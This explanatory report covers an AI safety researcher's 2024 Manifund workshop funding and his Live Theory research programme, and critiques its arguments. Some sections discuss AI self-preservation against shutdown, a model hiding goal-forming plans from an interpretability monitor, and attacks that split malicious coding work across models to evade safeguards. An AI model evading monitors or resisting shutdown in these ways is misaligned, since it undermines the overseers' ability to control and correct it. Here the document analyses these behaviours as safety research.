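# Manifund Funding for Sahil's Live Theory Programme

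## What did Sahil raise money for on Manifund in 2024, and who gave it?

In autumn 2024 the AI safety researcher Sahil raised $8,555 on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, for a workshop at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England. Eight donations covered a little under half of the $17,815 he had asked for, and the workshop went ahead in November. Sahil, in *[AI Safety Workshop @ EA Hotel] Autostructures*, presented it as a project for "creating culture and technology around AI interfaces for conceptual sensemaking". That is, he wanted new ways for researchers to develop and share ideas with the help of AI. The appeal was only for the workshop, which belonged to a larger programme, Live Theory, in which AI would turn an informal insight into a formal theory suited to each context.

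AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and alignment is the part of it concerned with getting an AI to pursue what people want. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Sahil does conceptual alignment research, which uses mainly argument and theory to work out what it would mean for an AI to be safe or to share human aims. For example, one of his collaborators sought funding on Manifund for a project called *Collaborating with Sahil K to develop a DAG formalism to express instrumentality*. The collaborator wanted to develop a diagram in which an arrow from x to y means that x serves the goal y, instead of the usual meaning that x causes y. Such a diagram might make it possible to state precisely when part of an AI has stopped serving the same ends as the rest.

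Sahil mostly goes by one name, but *Live Governance*, Manifund's page for a related project, gives his full name as Sahil Kulshrestha. In the workshop appeal he described himself as formerly of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. He was now founding an AI safety organisation. He listed degrees in engineering, mathematics, economics and computer science, but gave no dates or job titles for either affiliation. In *High Actuation Spaces*, his proposal for an earlier project on settings where changes can be made very quickly and with very little effort, he used a MIRI email address and credited conversations with Abram Demski and others at MIRI as the main source of the ideas. He also accepted the label "deconfusion" for the work, a term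 in the field for clearing up muddled concepts before trying to solve problems with them. Sahil led the project at AI Safety Camp 2024, a programme in which small teams work under a research lead.

### How Manifund moves money

In its review of 2023, Manifund described three programmes: impact certificates, regranting and an open call for applications. Together they had allocated about $2 million to dozens of projects, mostly in AI safety and in causes favoured by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

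An applicant posts a public proposal with a funding goal and a lower minimum, and donors then pledge money. On an early copy of Sahil's appeal, Manifund promised to return donors' money if the project missed its minimum or failed to win approval. Avinash A asked for $30,000 for *Terminal Boundary Systems and the Limits of Self-Explanation*, with a minimum of $15,000. According to the page, payment required a signed grant agreement, the minimum sum and Manifund's approval, but not the full goal. Sahil's minimum is not public, but Manifund lists his project as an active grant, so $8,555 must have been enough.

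According to the announcement of Manifund's regranting programme, its staff check that a grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission, then send the money to the recipient's account on the site for withdrawal. They are not required to judge the quality of the research. Manifund's *Grant Agreement* for a 2026 project restricts the grant to the stated project unless the charity agrees otherwise in advance. If Sahil accepted similar terms in 2024, he could not have moved the donations to other parts of Live Theory without that agreement.

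Whoever funds a project judges its quality. The funder may be an ordinary donor giving their own money or a regrantor, someone a larger donor has trusted with a budget to give away. Manifund launched regranting with 14 regrantors, who each had between $50,000 and $400,000. It expected them to explain every grant in writing, which ordinary donors don't have to do.

### The appeal

Sahil set out seven goals. The organisers wanted to validate some of the hypotheses behind Live Theory, build tools for thinking that people could use straight away, and bring established conceptual researchers together with engineers. They also wanted to help newcomers to AI safety make better plans, and to practise "opportunity modeling", which means planning for what AI will make possible as well as what it may endanger. The sixth goal was to experiment with technology that does not abuse its users, and the seventh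 was to produce some ordinary engineering and cultural output as a stepping stone to the new organisation.

A donor would have struggled to check most of this afterwards. Sahil did not say which hypotheses the workshop would test, or what result would count against them. His collaborator's appeal for the diagram project, which came out of the same research agenda and was no less abstract, was more specific. It included an hour count for each stage (80 hours on one branch of mathematics, 30 on finding out whether the central construction was possible), a plan for what to do if that construction failed, and a commitment to treat failure as a negative result worth publishing. The collaborator still warned that the lack of precedent made timelines and deliverables hard to assess. Conceptual work is hard to plan in this way, but some planning is possible. A workshop is also less structured than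 a four-month research project, and nobody would expect an hour count for one.

The budget listed in the appeal covered venue hire, food, prizes, credits for participants to use AI models, posters, marketers, whiteboards, flights to Britain and a salary for the organisers. Sahil linked to a spreadsheet for the breakdown, and the appeal itself does not show how much of the $17,815 was for the salary or any other item. It also gives no order of priority in case the money fell short, as it did.

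In addition to the donations, CEEALAR, the charity that runs the EA Hotel, had offered to pay for the venue and meals at a week-long workshop that November. Sahil mentioned the offer in answer to Manifund's standard question about money raised over the previous twelve months, and he named no other funder. He did not explain why the budget also included venue and food, but it was probably because the spreadsheet also covered two smaller events before the workshop, which would have had their own room and catering costs. Either way, the $8,555 understates the support available for the workshop.

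Aditya Arpitha Prasad, the co-organiser, was one of two people on the main team. He was a doctoral student at the Indian Institute of Science who built up the AI safety community in India and had worked for more than a year with a grants team at the Centre for Effective Altruism. His Manifund profile, *Aditya Arpitha Prasad*, shows that he had already raised $1,000 there to hand out copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel popular among people in AI safety, and later accounted for the spending by printer and number of copies. He recorded signing the grant agreement on 6 April 2024, filing the withdrawal form on 24 May and having the funds in his Indian bank account on 26 June. No money from the workshop appeal passed through his account.

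Manifund asks applicants how their project might fail. Sahil and Prasad thought both the chance and the cost of serious failure low, "since this is just a hackathon", a short event where people build prototypes. They listed four possibilities anyway:

- logistical trouble might force them to cancel, with visas as one possible cause, though the main organisers already had theirs;
- nobody might come, which they considered already disproved by the response so far;
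- the event might be too chaotic, or waste or mislead its participants, which they considered disproved for an event of weekend length;
- someone might leave and found a company, or build a tool, that made AI more powerful at the expense of safety.

Only the last item concerns anything beyond the event, and it is a real concern for any project that helps people build better AI tools. The organisers' first goal was to validate hypotheses, but they did not consider that the hypotheses might be wrong, or that a week of building prototypes might bring them no closer to an answer.

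### The hackathons before the workshop

An earlier Manifund page covers the two smaller events. It was a funding request for "a series of in-person hackathons" on AI assistants for conceptual alignment research, with the Blackpool event as the third. The organisers had just run the first, which they called the "0th version", and reported 27 sign-ups, 5 submissions and 2 judges over two and a half days, with hardly any marketing. They planned another for the following weekend.

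Those numbers show some interest and a modest output. The organisers gave sign-ups but not how many people took part, what the five teams built or what the judges thought. They promised a report, and said they might share the submissions after sorting out who owned the intellectual property. By the time of the workshop appeal, they had run both trial events and claimed "great feedback", but the report was still to come. The format is slightly unclear, because the workshop appeal describes one event as online and the other as in person, while Prasad wrote of enjoying the "previous iterations in Bangalore".

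The hackathon page was probably an earlier version of the workshop appeal, not a separate request for money. Both link to the same budget spreadsheet, name the same two organisers, cite the same offer from CEEALAR and share most of their wording on goals and risks. The dates also fit. In a progress update on his book project, Prasad mentioned an AI safety hackathon on the first two weekends of October 2024. If he meant these events, the organisers wrote the hackathon page between the two weekends and rewrote it around Blackpool after the second. It is unclear whether they edited the original listing or replaced it with a new one. There is no sign that the earlier version raised any money, as it displays no total and Prasad's account has no income from it.

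### The donors and their reasons

Four of the people who gave to the workshop also left comments, and Manifund prints the size of a donor's gift beside their name.

| Donor | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Blake Borgeson | $3,000 | 35% |
| Orpheus Lummis | $150 | 2% |
| Robin Wren Prospect | $75 | 1% |
| Connor McCormick | $20 | under 1% |
| Donors who did not comment | $5,310 | 62% |
| Total | $8,555 | 100% |

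The $3,000 label appears twice because Borgeson commented twice, but Manifund's *Blake Borgeson* lists only one gift to the workshop. The named donors therefore gave $3,245 in total. If each of them gave once, the remaining $5,310 came from four other donations averaging more than $1,300, so at least one donor who didn't comment gave far more than any named donor except Borgeson.

Borgeson admitted to being "new to the theory" and was glad to support people exploring unusual ideas about how AI and humanity might lead to "life and goodness". In the second comment, Borgeson added that the approach was "fun to think about" and offered some hope. Prospect thought that getting excited about wholesome AI was a smart direction. McCormick's entire reason was "Sahil good". Lummis came closest to discussing the substance of the project, writing that it seemed worth exploring how to redesign the machinery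 beneath formal theories to take advantage of AI. Most of that sentence repeats the organisers' description of the project word for word. It shows that Lummis had read some of their material and found it promising, which the other comments don't establish, but it contains no independent argument.

Some of the donors had connections to the organisers' world. Lummis, who runs a project called AI Safety Events, took part in AI Safety Camp in 2024, according to Manifund's *Orpheus Lummis*. Sahil led a team there that year, though the two may not have worked together. Prasad, commenting on another project, wrote that he knew Lummis. PipeSeed's *Blake Borgeson*, an undated investor database entry, lists Borgeson as a board member of MIRI, where Sahil used to be. This is weak evidence, since such databases are often out of date. These connections are not improper and are hard to avoid in a small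 field, but they do suggest that donors relied partly on trust in Sahil where they might otherwise have read the proposal more closely. McCormick's two words suggest the same, and when Borgeson later supported a related project, the first reason given was that Sahil had recommended it.

Borgeson was not using a regranting budget. The account shows a $3,000 deposit and a matching $3,000 gift, the pattern of someone giving their own money. It is unclear whether the silent donors were regranting. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* names the regrantor behind each grant in its 2025 cycle, including $15,000 from Richard Ngo for a later residency in the same programme, but that list begins in April 2025, months after the workshop. Regranting is unlikely, though, because a regrantor in 2024 should have left a written explanation, and there is none among the comments on the appeal.

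The appeal drew seven comments. Prasad, who was on the team, wrote two, one cheering the project on and one announcing that the workshop had ended successfully. Donors wrote the other five, in which they didn't ask about the budget, the organisers' pay, the missing report on the hackathons or what the workshop would have to produce to count as a success. They may have asked in private or worked through the long explanation that Sahil linked at the top of the page, but they left no public record of it for other funders to use.

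That is a drawback, because public reasons can help a project later. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* describes how three regrantors' written rationales for Timaeus, an AI safety research group, served as evidence when the group applied to larger funders. A larger funder reading the comments on Autostructures could learn that a few people liked the idea and thought well of Sahil. But the sums were small. In the discussion under the regranting announcement, one of Manifund's founders preferred speed to teamwork for grants below about $20,000, and a donor giving $20 or $150 has little reason to audit a workshop. Small size is a weaker justification for the $5,310 that came with no public reason.

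## What are High Actuation Spaces and Live Theory?

"High-actuation space" is Sahil's term for a setting where changes take very little effort and time, though still some. Live Theory applies the idea to research, assuming that AI will be able to produce a formal theory almost as easily as a person pictures an object.

The imagination is Sahil's first example of such a space. Someone asked to picture a laptop with zebra stripes can do so almost at once, because their brain physically rearranges itself, while painting a real laptop takes much longer. Sahil expects AI to make more of the outside world behave like the imagination, so he wants to study the settings that already do.

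This became the project he led at AI Safety Camp. Nicky Pochinkov (2023), in *AISC 2024*, listed it among the camp's projects on agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed systems are. *AI Safety Camp*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, dates that list to 27 November 2023. According to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the organisers help project leads improve their proposals in October and open applications for team members in November. Sahil therefore probably finished the document in autumn 2023, a year before the workshop.

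### The objection to idealised intelligence

Alignment theorists often reason about an ideal agent, one so capable that it never picks a strategy when another would serve it better. They do this with good reason, since a method that keeps today's systems safe may fail on much more capable ones. Sahil accepts that reason in *High Actuation Spaces*, but he thinks researchers go wrong when they treat a very extreme case as the limit itself.

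He illustrates the mistake with money. People have traded with cattle, coins, credit cards and cryptocurrency, each needing less physical material than the last. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the money of the future will need none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of money needs a tenth of the material of the one before. The amounts are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and zero looks close. If we instead measure thinness, which is one divided by the amount of material, the same series becomes 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Money with no material would be infinitely thin, which no finite number of steps can achieve. Both scales are correct. The error, which Sahil calls "chart slip", is switching from one scale to the other while keeping an intuition about distance that holds only on the first.

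He makes the same complaint about "substrate independence", the idea that a mind or a program is the same whatever it runs on. Even if a program can run on many kinds of hardware, that doesn't mean it can run on anything, and he wants researchers to track what changes from one kind to another.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that idealised reasoning gives wrong answers about AI. Engineers often ignore friction when it is small and get good results, and Sahil accepts that taking the limit is fine in some contexts. To make his case, he needs a conclusion that holds for the ideal agent but fails for every real one, however capable. His candidate is that single-minded optimisation may undermine itself, as a cancer does when it kills the body it grows in. In the proposal he hoped to turn this into a precise trade-off between observing the world and controlling it, but he had not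 yet done so.

### Money, and values as "internal currencies"

Money is also one of his main examples of a high-actuation space, where it is easy to make something but hard to make it matter. People accept a banknote because they expect others to accept it for the same reason, not because it has a famous face on it. Anyone can create a new cryptocurrency in minutes, but an exact copy of an established one would not immediately be worth as much. What matters in such a space depends largely on history and on what people already treat as settled. Once a currency is established, it greatly influences what people do.

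Sahil suggests that values in a mind work in a similar way, as "internal currencies". Philosophers and alignment researchers usually separate terminal values, which someone holds for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which are useful for getting something else. Money blurs the distinction, since people who first want it for what it buys can end up wanting it for its own sake. If values behave like money, an aim that starts as a means could become an end through use, and a mind's values would be more flexible than the fixed goals of an ideal agent. Sahil thinks deciding how to point an AI's caring at anything at all is about the hardest part of technical alignment, so a better account of how values form and change would matter a great deal.

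Sahil presents these implications as possibilities "to explore and justify". A currency has value because many separate people accept it, but he doesn't identify what corresponds to those people inside a single mind, or what they exchange. So the analogy is useful for raising questions about values, but can't yet be used to predict how a particular mind will behave.

### The argument for Live Theory

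The 2023 proposal used "live theory" as the name of a working method, a kind of explanation that does the opposite of breaking things into parts. By the time of the workshop, Sahil was describing High Actuation as the wider research context and Live Theory as one of several tracks within it. Some of the work in that context was more conventional. The diagram project that his collaborator proposed on Manifund was to produce theorems and proofs about a single notation, which is the kind of fixed product that Live Theory is supposed to go beyond.

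Sahil has summarised the argument in two lists of claims, one about AI and one about theory. Some claims describe the present and others are forecasts.

| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| To reach many people, designers copy a fixed structure, such as the code of a website | Description of the present |
| For a short period AI will stay only mildly creative, while its cost, delay and error rate fall and its use spreads | Forecast |
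| Cheap, fast AI can turn informal instructions into formal ones, such as comments into code | Partly true when he wrote it, but a forecast as regards speed and reliability |
| General theories exist to carry insights from one setting to another | View about the purpose of theories |
| They do so mainly through formalisms with parameters, such as equations | Description of the present |
| An equation with parameters is another fixed structure that people copy | Interpretation |

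He concludes from the first three claims that people will no longer need to share one structure to work together. AI will produce the structure a situation needs at the moment of use, a process he calls autostructuring. Attentive infrastructure means everyday systems with this ability built in. The other three claims extend the conclusion to research, where theorists will be able to generalise an insight without first finding a pattern common to all its instances.

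Of the two forecasts, only the fall in errors is essential to autostructuring. A more creative AI could also turn comments into code, though Sahil's division of labour, in which people provide the insight and AI works out the details, would become less natural if AI could provide the insight too. He expects AI to become far more transformative after this period, so the arrangement may not last long. Errors have to fall because Sahil wants generating a formalism to be as easy and reliable as setting x to 5 in an equation, and AI could become very cheap without becoming that reliable.

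The claim about the purpose of theories is also disputable. Theories carry insights between settings, but they also give people something fixed to test. Newton's law of gravitation predicted a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, and astronomers could see the discrepancy because the law was the same for every planet. A theory that adjusted itself to each planet might have hidden the problem.

### From substitution to "smart substitution"

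Ordinary generalisation works by putting values into a fixed form. Distance equals speed times time, so a car that travels at 60 miles an hour for two hours covers 120 miles. A train has different numbers but the same equation. Sahil wants to replace this step with "smart substitution", in which the form itself can change:

1. A researcher writes a formalism-prompt, a partial and informal specification of an idea. Sahil also calls this a metaformalism.
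2. Someone who wants to use the idea supplies a context, such as their discipline and the problem they are working on.
3. AI completes the prompt into a full formal definition for that context, much as a compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run.
4. The user works with the definition in the ordinary way and puts in values where it has variables.

Sahil's example is "power", which theorists in several disciplines would like to define. They would write down what they intuitively mean by it, and AI would produce a definition for each discipline within milliseconds. He doesn't give the prompt or any of the definitions, so as an illustration, suppose the prompt is "power is the ability to make a difference to what happens".

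The first context is a committee in which Ann has 50 votes, Ben has 49 and Cara has 1, and a motion needs 51 to pass. A suitable definition of a member's power might be the share of the other members' possible voting combinations in which that member decides the result. The other two members can vote in four ways. Ann decides the result in three of them, so her power is 3/4. Ben decides it only when Ann votes for the motion and Cara votes against, and Cara only when Ann votes for it and Ben votes against. Ben and Cara therefore each have a power of 1/4, although Ben has 49 times as many votes as Cara.

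The second context is a robot in a corridor of nine squares. A suitable definition of power might be the number of squares the robot can occupy within two moves, including its current one. That number is five in the middle of the corridor and three at either end, so the robot has more power in the middle.

Both definitions fit the prompt, but changing a number won't turn one into the other, because the robot's definition refers to squares and the committee's refers to fellow voters. The traditional approach in mathematics is to look for a broader definition that covers both. Sahil thinks such definitions leave out too much of what is specific to each case, and he wants the informal prompt to be the general result.

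Researchers already do something like this by hand. Sahil cites the economists Guido Lorenzoni and Iván Werning, who use several formal models to explore the idea that inflation comes from conflict over relative prices, and don't try to reduce the models to one. Their work is good evidence that a single insight can be useful in more than one formal version, but weaker evidence for Live Theory, because two experts chose the models and other economists have time to check them.

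Sahil distinguishes the proposal from autoformalisation, which usually means translating a human proof into a language that a computer can check. There, the mathematics already exists and AI makes it more precise. A formalism-prompt leaves the definitions to be settled later, and different users may end up with different ones.

### Interfaces, lazy and live

The organisers planned to begin with interfaces, which are easier to build than theories. Sahil's simplest example is a text document. Word processors offer bold, italics and underline, but overlining words is mostly impractical. The style is lost when the text is pasted into another program, many fonts don't support it, and readers won't know what it means. If everyone added their favourite styles to the shared format, it would become unmanageable.

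With autostructuring, the writer's interface could support overlines while a colleague's showed the same words underlined. The two would no longer need the same list of styles, because AI would translate between them. But the AI would have to understand what each person meant. If the colleague already used underlining for book titles, turning overlines into underlines would be misleading.

Sahil gives a recipe for finding other structures to replace. A designer picks a fixed structure, such as the groups in a messaging app, and imagines replacing it with a clever person who can spend hours on each decision. That person could read a message, get to know everyone involved and work out who would benefit from it. The designer then imagines the same decision taking milliseconds and asks what hints the person would need from users. In the messaging example, this leads to an app where someone writes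 to "friends who are into jiu jitsu" and AI picks the recipients, taking into account what each friend has asked to receive.

He calls a design live if it anticipates AI becoming extremely cheap, fast and integrated into everything else. A lazy design adds AI to an existing product and leaves the underlying structure alone. His comparisons include these:

| Problem | Fixed structure | Lazy design | Live design |
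|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching economics | One textbook for everyone | A chatbot that summarises the textbook | The author writes a book-prompt, and AI turns it into a different textbook for each reader |
| Publishing a private conversation | Someone edits out the private parts | AI writes one summary without them | Speakers say "privacy here" as they talk, and AI makes a suitable version for each reader |
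| Regulating buildings | A uniform building code | A chatbot that answers questions about the code | The law states an objective, and AI advises whether a plan meets it in that location |
| Sharing mathematical insights | Formal definitions | AI that helps to write and check proofs | Researchers share formalism-prompts |

Sahil also considers it lazy to assume that a future AI will do everything, because that gives a designer nothing specific to work on. He doesn't want endless variation either. One of his design principles is that users should be able to undo AI's changes easily, and he suggests limiting an AI that reorganises someone's chat channels to five categories of four channels each.

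The building example shows that a fixed structure can offer predictability as well as easy copying. Sahil's sample objective is that 90% of new houses should withstand a once-in-100-years disaster. That target applies to the houses as a group, so it doesn't tell a builder whether a particular house may be among the other 10%. A uniform code is clumsier, but it gives two builders with the same plan the same answer, which they can find out in advance. A live version would need some other way to provide that certainty. The textbook is an easier case, since a reader who dislikes the result can ask for another.

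### Opportunity modelling

Live designs depend on AI being cheaper and better than it was in 2024, so Sahil also wanted participants to practise planning for such changes. Opportunity modelling sets out assumptions about what AI may make possible, much as security researchers use threat models to set out assumptions about a danger. Sahil finds it suspect when an AI safety organisation plans ten years ahead but ignores how AI might change its own research within three to five. He compares the problem to predicting the future from the telegraph. Someone might have foreseen that messages would become cheaper and faster without imagining that children would go to school by video call.

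The method places each proposal on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis is adaptivity, or how capable the AI must be for the proposal to work. Sahil prefers this word to "intelligence" because people tend to argue about how to define intelligence. The vertical axis is adoption, or how widely people must take up the proposal. A tool built for personal use needs almost no adoption, while a broad cultural change needs a lot. The chart extends below zero adoption to include opportunities to reject a technology, which may come only once the technology has become alarming.

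Sahil is most interested in proposals that need moderate adaptivity and high adoption. An overline tool for one person needs little adoption, but a system that translates everyone's styles fits both criteria. He argues that people neglect such collective changes and have the best chance of influencing them before habits become fixed. It is also hard to predict what the most advanced AI will look like, but people can influence how they use the AI they have.

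The chart is a reasonable prompt for discussion because it separates what a proposal needs from AI and what it needs from people, which enthusiasts for a technology often confuse. But neither axis measures how likely a proposal is to succeed or how much good it would do. High adoption is also hard to achieve, because the first users have little reason to join a system that is useful only when everyone has it.

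### Checking agreement and replacing proof

Sahil acknowledges that Live Theory would need new kinds of proof and new ways to relate one formalism to another, and that both were "still under conceptual investigation" when he announced the workshop. *Research*, by Groundless, the group that later formed around the programme, lists papers, recorded talks and software demonstrations. None of the titles mentions a method for either task, though the talks run to many hours and may touch on them.

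The committee example shows why the first task is hard. Suppose that AI completes the same prompt for a second user and defines power as a member's share of the votes. Ben now has 49 times as much power as Cara, whereas the earlier definition gave them equal power. In ordinary mathematics, two definitions are equivalent if each follows from the other, and these two are not. But the prompt is informal and both definitions arguably fit it, so there is no mechanical way to decide which is faithful to the idea. A user who received only one of them would have no reason to suspect a problem. A faulty interface is usually easier to notice, because the person using it can see the problem.

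The theorists might remedy this by attaching test cases to the prompt, such as a requirement that a member whose vote can never change the result must have no power. That would rule out the definition based on vote share, since a member can hold votes that never make a difference. But every such test is a fixed formal requirement that all users share, and with enough of them the prompt would start to resemble the traditional general definition it was supposed to replace. Live Theory would then be a matter of degree, with people deciding how much of an idea to fix in advance and how much they can safely leave to AI.

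Once AI has produced a definition, people or machines can prove theorems about it in the usual way. But they can't prove that the definition captures the original insight, because the insight has no formal statement to compare it with. A theorem about one definition also doesn't automatically hold for another. In a conventional general theory, a result proved once applies wherever the theory's assumptions hold. Someone using formalism-prompts who proved a theorem about power in committees would have to prove it again for robots, or justify the translation between the two definitions, before applying it there.

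## Would Live Theory make AI safer?

Proving a result again in each setting might be worth the trouble if AI changes so quickly that any fixed definition of danger soon goes out of date. Sahil and his collaborators argue that it does, and that Live Theory would help safety researchers keep up. They also argue that misalignment is a failure of sensitivity, and that alignment is a relationship between people and AI, which nobody can design from a distance. Their point about changing dangers is the best supported. The other two describe what a safe AI would be like, but don't yet explain how to make one.

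### Dangers that change form

*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a project that grew out of Sahil's work, focuses on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI's behaviour from the parts inside its neural network. The project's researchers think the field takes a risk by assuming that those parts will stay similar enough for today's tools to keep working and will remain a good guide to what the system does. Both assumptions can fail when a system's "substrate" changes. The substrate is whatever the system runs on or within, such as its chips, network design or surrounding software.

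Suppose researchers have built a probe that detects when a model is forming a goal. A company then connects the model to software that lets it keep notes and use other programs. Part of the model's plan may now be in the notes, where the probe can't find it, even though the model hasn't changed.

A danger can also be spread across several systems. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could obtain insecure code by giving the difficult but innocent parts of the job to a strong model with good safeguards and the simple, malicious parts to a weaker one. Someone who inspected only the strong model would have seen nothing wrong. Nate Soares of MIRI has described a more speculative case, in which an AI trained never to think deceptively restates its problem in abstract terms and arrives at a deceptive plan without setting off any alarm.

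A more general theory would not necessarily do better. The sorting methods quicksort and mergesort are equally fast by the usual theoretical measure, but on a real computer quicksort makes better use of the cache, a small memory that the processor can reach about 300 times faster than main memory. Skilled people have to work out such details case by case. The MoSSAIC researchers hope that with Live Theory this work would take so little effort that one informal account of deception could yield a new definition, and then a new monitor, whenever the substrate changed.

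The researchers have good evidence that dangers can move out of a tool's reach, but less evidence that AI-written definitions are the remedy. A monitor has to be correct as well as up to date. If nobody can check mechanically whether a definition is faithful to the original idea, a bad definition of deception could let a deceptive system pass. The researchers also want their tools in use before AI can freely redesign itself, which leaves them an unknown amount of time. They admit that much of the proposal is speculative and don't claim that Live Theory is the only solution.

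### Alignment as a relationship

In *What, if not agency?* (2025), Abram Demski explains the wider vision for readers who had tried to follow Sahil's ideas and given up. He presents it as a mixture of his own thinking and Sahil's that possibly neither of them fully endorses.

Demski starts from how people protect one another. If someone has an infection, their immune system responds first, then perhaps the person, their family, a doctor and eventually a hospital. He calls this a network of care, and suggests that alignment should aim for something like a healthy network. In his account, AI becomes dangerous when it is powerful and indifferent to the concerns that the network protects. This also describes people who misuse AI, since they too have escaped the people and institutions that would normally stop them. One commenter objected that the account doesn't cover incompetence, such as when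 a surgeon cares a great deal but still cuts the wrong artery.

On this view, engineers should stop trying to build an independent agent that happens to share human aims. Demski compares such an agent to a robot superhero who fixes everything. He prefers technology that works like a robotic suit and makes its wearer the superhero, which he calls "co-agency". Developers would build many systems that serve particular people well, and these would gradually become part of the network of care.

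This approach avoids having to write down human values once, in a form that would withstand a far more capable AI looking for loopholes. But a system can serve its users well for years because it has had no opportunity to do otherwise. Demski recognises this problem, noting that an AI that deliberately formalised people's values in a subtly wrong way wouldn't really be part of the network. The approach therefore works only if the risk of AI acting against people on its own initiative is mild or arrives late.

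### Why Sahil expects that risk to come late

Sahil thinks it is hard to build a machine that cares about its own survival. If a person's mind were copied into a computer simulation, the copy would still try to keep its simulated body at a safe temperature, even though its survival would depend on the temperature of the chip. He expects AI to have a similar blind spot for some time, so that even a very intelligent system would defend itself half-heartedly, like someone who knows they should see a doctor but never goes. Sahil has also predicted that adding a goal-seeking program to a capable model will be much harder than people assume, and that the poor fit between them will leave gaps that let people shut the system down.

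Demski is most sceptical of this part. He agrees that copying a mind could break the link between its thoughts and the things they are about, but he thinks a little extra work would repair it. The copy could learn that it was in a simulation and start to monitor the chip. He sees no argument yet that AI should take especially long to become skilled at self-preservation.

He also questions Sahil's comparison with people born unable to feel pain. Sahil believes they die younger because they lack the motivation to look after themselves, even though they know how. Demski is unsure of the facts, and suggests they may instead fail to notice injuries. In that case they lack information, and the comparison doesn't support a claim about motivation.

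Two commenters on the explainer raised further difficulties. One thought that current models accept being shut down because they pursue only short-term goals, and expected this to change within a decade. If so, self-preservation could develop as AI takes on longer tasks, whether or not it cares about its hardware. The other pointed out that humans are also careless about their own survival, and that an early superintelligence could be poorly integrated and still far more ruthless than humans. Even a half-hearted defence could be enough if it were better than the efforts of the people trying to switch the AI off.

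### What "sensitivity" means

In an essay on how people share meaning, Sahil compares the sensitivity he wants from AI to that of a friend who notices what you need. He describes unfairness as insensitivity to the differences between people, and death as an extreme case of insensitivity to someone being alive. He also applies the idea to an AI's use of words, imagining one that responds to a request to be more loving by adding heart emojis.

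One reader objected that a misaligned superintelligence could be extremely sensitive to context but use that sensitivity for its own goals. Sahil replied that by being sensitive to something he meant finding it meaningful and acting with care because of it, not just responding to it. In this sense, an AI moved only by its own goals is insensitive to anyone else's.

If sensitivity includes caring, as the reply suggests, then calling a misaligned AI insensitive only repeats that it doesn't care about what people care about. Two AI assistants might both know that a user is lonely, but one encourages the user to ring a friend while the other sells them a more expensive subscription. Both have adapted to the user equally well, and they differ only in their aims. Live Theory describes how AI could adapt to context, but not how developers could ensure it has the first assistant's aims.

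Sahil accepted part of this. He wrote that giving machines more local information would not make them care, and that a personalised torture chamber would probably be worse than a standard one. He also insisted that Live Theory is about getting AI to internalise human values, and promised more detail in later posts. The reader answered that understanding a value is different from holding it, since a person can know exactly what you mean by "good" and do the opposite.

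Sensitivity is a more useful idea where nobody has a hostile aim. One of Sahil's collaborators borrows an example from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. In the nineteenth century, German governments replaced old forests with uniform plantations that were easier to manage and tax. Timber yields rose at first, but the forests later began to die because the officials' model had left out much of what kept them healthy. A theory that took account of local conditions might have prevented this, but it would not have protected the forest from someone who understood it perfectly and wanted to destroy it.

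Steve Petersen, whom Sahil credits with helping to shape the project, asked him what "sensitivity" was. Sahil has suggested that no single formal definition may cover all its meanings, and that near-future AI tools may make a "live" definition possible. This fits his programme, but people would need some idea of what sensitivity is before they could judge whether those tools were safe to rely on. Petersen had asked only for something more concrete, and a dozen agreed examples of sensitive and insensitive behaviour would be a start.

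### Can anyone steer the technology?

Even a good account of caring would achieve little if companies had no reason to build AI that way. A commenter on Demski's explainer doubted that people could shift AI towards a design that didn't also make it much more capable, and thought the drive to replace human workers was not a historical accident. Another reader liked the idea of technology that empowers people, but admitted to often just wanting AI to do the work. For example, someone who needs a tax return done may not want technology that makes them better at doing tax returns.

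When Sahil announced the workshop, he called highly customised software inevitable, even if companies paused work on more advanced models, and warned that careless design would leave people more isolated and dependent. He hopes to influence how people use AI. This is realistic for what he calls soloware, programs that people make for themselves with AI's help, because nobody needs a company's permission to write one. It is much less realistic for the most capable models, which only a few companies can afford to train. Soloware may also create a safety problem because, as another commenter warned, the cause of a failure is harder to trace when everyone's tools are different.

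### The forecast after 2026

Sahil planned for a period in which AI would be widely used but "only mildly creative". MoSSAIC later compared this AI to a graduate student who can produce fairly original mathematics but needs guidance about what is worth doing.

In May 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that a general-purpose model had on its own disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a prominent problem in geometry. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. That August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten more open problems, which the company's next model had found for about $2,000 in total. People used the same model to write up the arguments, and it then translated each into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

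These results support Sahil's forecast that AI would make it easy to turn informal reasoning into formal mathematics. But mathematicians already agreed on what these problems meant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a commentary on the August results, explains that Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person must still judge whether it is the right statement, and a mistake produces "a theorem that is true and off target". For a concept such as deception, there is no agreed statement to compare the Lean version with.

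A formal proof may also fail to convey the insight behind it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen complained that OpenAI's write-up of one of the ten results introduced its central idea deep in the paper without highlighting it, and that the Lean proof gave no understanding. Researchers using an AI-written definition of deception would need that kind of understanding to notice when the definition no longer applied.

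These systems are no longer "only mildly creative", though people may still have an advantage in deciding what to work on. OpenAI (2026) summarises a conversation in March between the mathematician Terence Tao and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, who noted that frontier research still depended on human judgement and creativity. The geometry result came two months later. After the ten results in August, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier was often just asking the right question and letting the model work.

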